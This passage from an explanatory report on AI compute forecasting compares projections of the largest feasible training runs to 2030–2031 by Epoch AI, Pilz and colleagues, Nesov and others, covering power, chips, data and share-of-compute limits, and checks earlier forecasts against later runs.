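The compute identity also works for hardware that nobody has built yet. Forecasters replace the chips in a known cluster with a projection of future supply:

largest possible run = chips in the world × one lab's share × share of the lab's chips in one run × FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × seconds

Some forecasts leave out the first three factors and extrapolate from the past growth of the largest clusters. Both methods estimate the largest run a lab could carry out. Forecasting what labs will train also requires predicting how much of their hardware they will want to use for one model.

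### Four limits for 2030

In August 2024, Epoch AI asked whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030. The largest runs at the time used about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and six more years at that rate would bring them to 2 × 10^29. The researchers estimated the largest run that each of four constraints would allow on its own.

| Constraint | What one run could use in 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
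|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1–5 GW | 1 × 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power across several US sites | 2–45 GW | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 1 × 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Latency | As many steps as fit in the run | 3 × 10^30 to 1 × 10^32 |

The power estimate starts from Llama 3, whose 16,000 H100s needed about 27 MW including cooling. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would be 5,000 times as large. But Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient by 2030, 8-bit training to double that gain, and runs to last three times as long. Together these changes cut the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would need about 200 times Llama 3's power, or 6 GW.

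To find out whether one company could get that much, the researchers assumed that US data center capacity would grow 15% a year, from 40 GW to 90 GW. Ordinary computing would take 60 GW and leave 30 GW for AI. If the best-equipped company had a third of that and used 80% of its share for one run, the run would get 8 GW.

This result depends most on how fast data center capacity grows, because ordinary computing uses the first 60 GW. Epoch AI considered growth of 10% to 30% a year achievable. The same calculation leaves 3 GW for the training run at 10% growth and 35 GW at 30%.

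The 80% figure matters more for forecasting what labs will do than for estimating what they could do. GPT-6 Astra's training run used about 15% of the computing power OpenAI had at the end of 2025. This does not refute the limit, because OpenAI could have used more, but replacing 80% with 15% would make a forecast of actual runs less than a fifth as large.

The chip estimate assumes that production grows by 30 to 100% a year, limited mainly by advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory. The data estimate has the widest range. Epoch AI put the text on the public web at about 500 trillion tokens, enough for a run of 8 × 10^28 FLOP at 20 tokens per parameter. Images and video could add much more, but nobody knows how many text tokens an image is worth for training, and Epoch AI considered values from 2 to 290. Its estimate excludes AI-generated text, which might remove the data limit but could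 double the compute a run needs.

Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030, with power the first constraint on larger runs and chips the second. A single 5 GW campus would need more than 300 days to complete a run of that size. A 6.7-month run there, the best length if methods improve sixfold a year, would reach about 1.4 × 10^29 FLOP.

### Two million chips and 9 gigawatts

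*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) extrapolates from past growth instead of modelling supply. It fits trends to 57 systems that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they opened between 2019 and early 2025, then applies the growth rates to Colossus 1, the largest system in March 2025.

| | Yearly growth | March 2025 | June 2026 | June 2028 | June 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
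| 16-bit speed (FLOP/s) | 2.5-fold | 2 × 10^20 | 5 × 10^20 | 3 × 10^21 | 2 × 10^22 |
| Chips | 1.6-fold | 200,000 | 300,000 | 800,000 | 2 million |
| Power | 2.0-fold | 300 MW | 600 MW | 2 GW | 9 GW |
| Hardware cost | 1.9-fold | $7 billion | $14 billion | $50 billion | $200 billion |

Pilz and colleagues then checked whether the 2030 system was plausible. Two million chips would be between 1% and 27% of that year's production, depending on how fast factories expand. The cost, plus about $90 billion for the buildings, was in line with plans such as the $500 billion Stargate project. Power looked like the hardest requirement to meet, since the system would need 9 GW, the output of about nine nuclear reactors, and no known industrial site uses that much. They expected companies to get around this by splitting training runs across sites.

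This forecast is of hardware, so the size of the run depends on how long a lab uses that hardware. At 40% utilisation, the 2030 system would perform 7 × 10^28 FLOP in 100 days and twice that in 6.7 months. Labs cannot keep lengthening runs to make up for slower hardware growth. Pilz and colleagues calculated that if runs continued to lengthen 1.4-fold a year, the largest would last 16 months by 2030, well past the best length.

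The projection is most sensitive to how quickly system speed grows, because a small difference in the annual rate compounds over five years. The speed of company-owned systems grew 2.7-fold a year, and at that rate the 2030 system would be about 1.5 times as fast as projected. At 3.3-fold a year, the largest site's growth rate since 2024, it would be more than four times as fast as projected.

### Nesov's projection to 2031

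Vladimir Nesov's 2026 projection starts from the total power of the hardware a leading lab owns or rents, and assigns part of it to pretraining. A model released in a given year trains on hardware available at the end of the previous year.

| Year of model | Lab's total power | Power for pretraining | Main chips | Pretraining compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1–2 GW | 0.3 GW | H100 or Trainium2 | 1.3 × 10^27 |
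| 2027 | 3–4 GW | 1 GW | Blackwell or Trainium2 | 6 × 10^27 |
| 2028 | 10 GW | 3 GW | Blackwell | 2 × 10^28 |
| 2029 | 17 GW | 5 GW | Rubin | 8 × 10^28 |
| 2030 | 28 GW | 7 GW | Rubin | 1 × 10^29 |
| 2031 | 40 GW | 11 GW | Feynman, Nvidia's generation after Rubin | 2.2 × 10^29 |

The forecasts assume that each training run lasts three months and that the chips average 40% of their peak 8-bit speed. For 2028, 3 GW would power about 1.2 million Blackwell chips, each with a peak speed of 5,000 trillion FLOP/s. A run on those chips would use 1.9 × 10^28 FLOP.

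In Nesov's forecast, pretraining compute grows almost fourfold a year until 2028 and 2.2-fold a year after that. Growth slows because Nesov projected the labs' power after 2027 from a SemiAnalysis estimate of the world's future AI computing.

Nesov expects a text shortage from 2027 because he assumes that labs have 200 trillion unique tokens. Labs would compensate by repeating text and using larger models. The 2031 model would be trained on all of the text about four times and have 48 trillion active parameters, four times as many as it would have with unlimited text.

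The 2028 and 2031 figures depend most on the share of hardware that labs give to pretraining, which Nesov put at 25 to 30%. Both figures would fall by about half if labs used 15%, as OpenAI did for Astra, and would more than triple if they used all of it. For 2029 and 2030, numerical precision matters even more, because Rubin chips are 4.4 times as fast at 8 bits as at 16. A lab that still trained at 16 bits would get only 1.8 × 10^28 FLOP from the 2029 hardware.

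The three approaches nearly agree for 2028. Epoch AI's fourfold trend gives 1.3 × 10^28 FLOP, the system projected by Pilz and colleagues would perform 1.0 × 10^28 FLOP in 100 days, and Nesov's estimate of 2 × 10^28 FLOP at 8-bit precision would be 1 × 10^28 at 16-bit precision. This agreement is only weak evidence that they are right, because all three are based on the growth of a small number of clusters and models since about 2020.

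### Why growth may have to slow

The labs' computing has grown faster than the world's because they have taken a larger share of it each year. That cannot continue once they have most of it. In May 2026, Epoch AI illustrated the problem with two labs that together hold 20% of the world's AI computing. Their computing grows fourfold a year, as OpenAI's did in 2024 and 2025, while the world's grows threefold:

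share after t years = 20% × (4/3)^t

The two labs would have 36% of the world's supply after two years, 63% after four and 84% after five. In the sixth year they would need more than all of it.

From then on, the labs' computing capacity could grow fourfold a year only if the world's total did too, which would require sales of new capacity to quadruple each year. In 2025, the largest cloud companies spent about 70% more than the year before and new capacity grew 2.7-fold, so each dollar bought roughly 1.6 times as much computing. If that improvement continued, spending would have to grow 2.5-fold a year. Epoch AI says only that spending would have to more than double each year. Even annual doubling would raise it from about $1 trillion in 2027 to $8 trillion in 2030, nearly 8% of the world's current economic output.

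The labs may need the world's entire stock of computing power sooner than the illustration suggests. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the computing power of chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the world's stock grew at that rate, two labs with 20% of it at the end of 2025 would need all of it by the middle of 2029, instead of the middle of 2031.

AI could make the economy grow fast enough to pay for the chips. Epoch AI noted in 2024 that the world's workers earn about $60 trillion a year, so AI that could do much of their work would justify trillions in investment. But investors would have to pay for most of the hardware before the economy grew, unless labs could produce that growth with the hardware they already had.

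Cheaper chips would also help, but probably not enough. If spending kept growing 70% a year, each dollar would have to buy about 2.4 times as much computing every year to sustain fourfold growth, and the long-run improvement has been about 1.3-fold a year. A new generation of chips can bring a large gain in one year, but labs would need such a gain every year.

The stock would also keep growing if spending stopped rising, because companies would still add chips each year. Suppose the stock has tripled in the past year, spending then stays flat, and each dollar buys 30% more computing power every year. If no old chips wear out, the stock grows by about 90% in the first year, 60% in the second and 50% in the third, compared with 200% in the year it tripled.

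Labs could also use a larger share of their chips for a single run. Going from Astra's 15% to all of a lab's chips would allow a run almost seven times as large, if the chips could work as one training system. At fourfold yearly growth, that would postpone the slowdown in run size by about 16 months, but would leave the lab no chips for customers or experiments.

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, published in September 2025, is more optimistic, concluding that growth will probably continue to 2030. The most credible reasons it gives for why growth might change include a loss of investor confidence, tight regulation, shortages of chips or energy, and AI taking over much of AI research. This does not necessarily contradict the argument about shares, because with threefold growth in the world's computing, the labs would not run out of room to increase their shares until after 2030.

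### How earlier forecasts fared

*Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (Scharre 2024) reviews several early forecasts which warned that growth in training compute could not last. In 2018, Ryan Carey calculated that the cost of the largest run would reach $20 billion, his limit for a private company, by 2021 or 2022. In 2022, Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser calculated that costs would exceed the size of the US economy by mid-2027 at the latest. Both calculations assumed that training compute would keep doubling about every three and a half months, and all three researchers presented their results as evidence that it would not. They were right, as later measurements put the doubling time for the largest models at seven months, and Grok 4 cost about $490 million to train in 2025.

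Ajeya Cotra's forecast, which assumed slower growth, was much more accurate. In 2020 she expected the largest training run to cost between $300 million and $1 billion by 2025.

Scharre's own projection starts from GPT-4 and uses the seven-month doubling time. It gives 2.3 × 10^26 FLOP in 2024, 8 × 10^27 in 2027 and 2.8 × 10^29 in 2030. He said these figures show what would happen if the trend continued and are not predictions.

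*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) estimates how many chips the world will make, which companies will get them and how those companies will use them. It supplements *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress in which an early version of a fictional model called Agent-2 is trained with 10^28 FLOP in late 2026.

The table compares forecasts with what outsiders know in 2026. The figures for Scharre and Epoch AI extend their growth rates to the year or month shown. Astra's range assumes 30 to 100 days of training at 40% utilisation and 16-bit precision.

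| Forecast | Expected | Actual or estimated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | Largest run costs $0.3–1 billion by 2025 | Grok 4, $0.49 billion | Within range |
| Scharre, March 2024 | Run of 2.4 × 10^27 FLOP in 2026 | Astra, 2.6–8.6 × 10^26 | About 3 to 9 times too high |
| Epoch AI, August 2024 | Run of 9 × 10^26 FLOP by September 2026 | Astra, 2.6–8.6 × 10^26 | Between accurate and 3.5 times too high |
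| Pilz and colleagues, April 2025 | System of 5 × 10^20 FLOP/s in June 2026 | Colossus 2, 1.1 × 10^21 | Half the actual figure |
| Dean, April 2025 | Run of 10^28 FLOP in late 2026 | Astra, 2.6–8.6 × 10^26 | More than 10 times too high |
| Nesov, 2025 | 400,000–500,000 chips at Abilene in 2026 | About 403,000 | Within range |

The accuracy of Pilz and colleagues' forecasts depends on what counts as one system. Colossus 2 as a whole had already passed their forecast for June 2027. But if SpaceXAI trains on groups of 220,000 GB300s, as Musk's statements suggest, one group performs 5.5 × 10^20 FLOP/s, almost exactly what Pilz and colleagues expected for 2026.

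Chip supply has also grown about as fast as forecast. Epoch AI's 2024 assumptions about the number and speed of new chips implied that new computing capacity would grow 1.9- to 2.9-fold a year, and the measured rate is 2.5-fold.

Forecasts of run sizes have been too high more often than too low. One reason is that a run starts on the hardware available months before the model's release. Labs have also chosen to use much of their new hardware for other work. The comparison is uncertain because OpenAI has not published Astra's total training compute, and another lab may have trained a larger model without saying so.

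A smooth trend can also hide long pauses in growth. In June 2026, Epoch AI expected no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. It expected sites in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, and at Meta's Hyperion to reach about 3.5 million and 3.7 million H100-equivalents, respectively, around the end of that year. A forecaster who looked only at early 2027 might wrongly conclude that growth had stopped.

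### What labs could train and what they will train

RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) is a public forecasting question about whether anyone will train a model with at least 10^27 FLOP before June 2027. At 40% utilisation and 16-bit precision, 100,000 Blackwell chips would take 116 days to reach that total, and the 400,000 at Abilene would take 29. OpenAI almost certainly could train such a model in time. Whether it will depends on what else it wants to do with the chips, and outsiders may not find out if it does.

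Regulators usually need to know what labs will train. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many models will exceed government thresholds such as 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028. Epoch AI extended past trends and projected more than 200 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2030. Anthropic's disclosure about its 2026 models is a reason to expect fewer.

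Forecasts of when AI will reach some level of ability, often called AI timelines, can use a limit on what labs could train to estimate how long rapid growth in training compute can last. Epoch AI's 2024 result implies that a model trained in 2030 could exceed GPT-4 in training compute by as large a factor as GPT-4 exceeded GPT-2. If some ability needs more compute than that, the slowdown afterwards could delay it for a long time. In *Slowdown After 2028*, Nesov argued that training compute would grow a third to a quarter as fast after 2027–2029, so growth like that of the six years after ChatGPT's release would take 20 to 25 years.

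A forecast of what labs will train contributes more directly to a timeline, by estimating how much compute labs will use to train a model in a given year. Dean's figures provide these estimates for the models in *AI 2027*. If the runs are smaller than forecast, the models can reach the same abilities on time only if methods improve faster than the scenario assumes. An error in run size therefore does not necessarily cause an equal error in ability.

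Better algorithms may also matter more than training compute. *My picture of the present in AI* attributes perhaps 60 to 80% of AI progress to better algorithms and the rest to larger training runs and more spending on data. If training compute accounted for all of the remaining 20 to 40% and its growth rate fell by two-thirds, overall progress would slow by 13 to 27%. The slowdown could be greater, because labs also need chips for the experiments that improve their algorithms.
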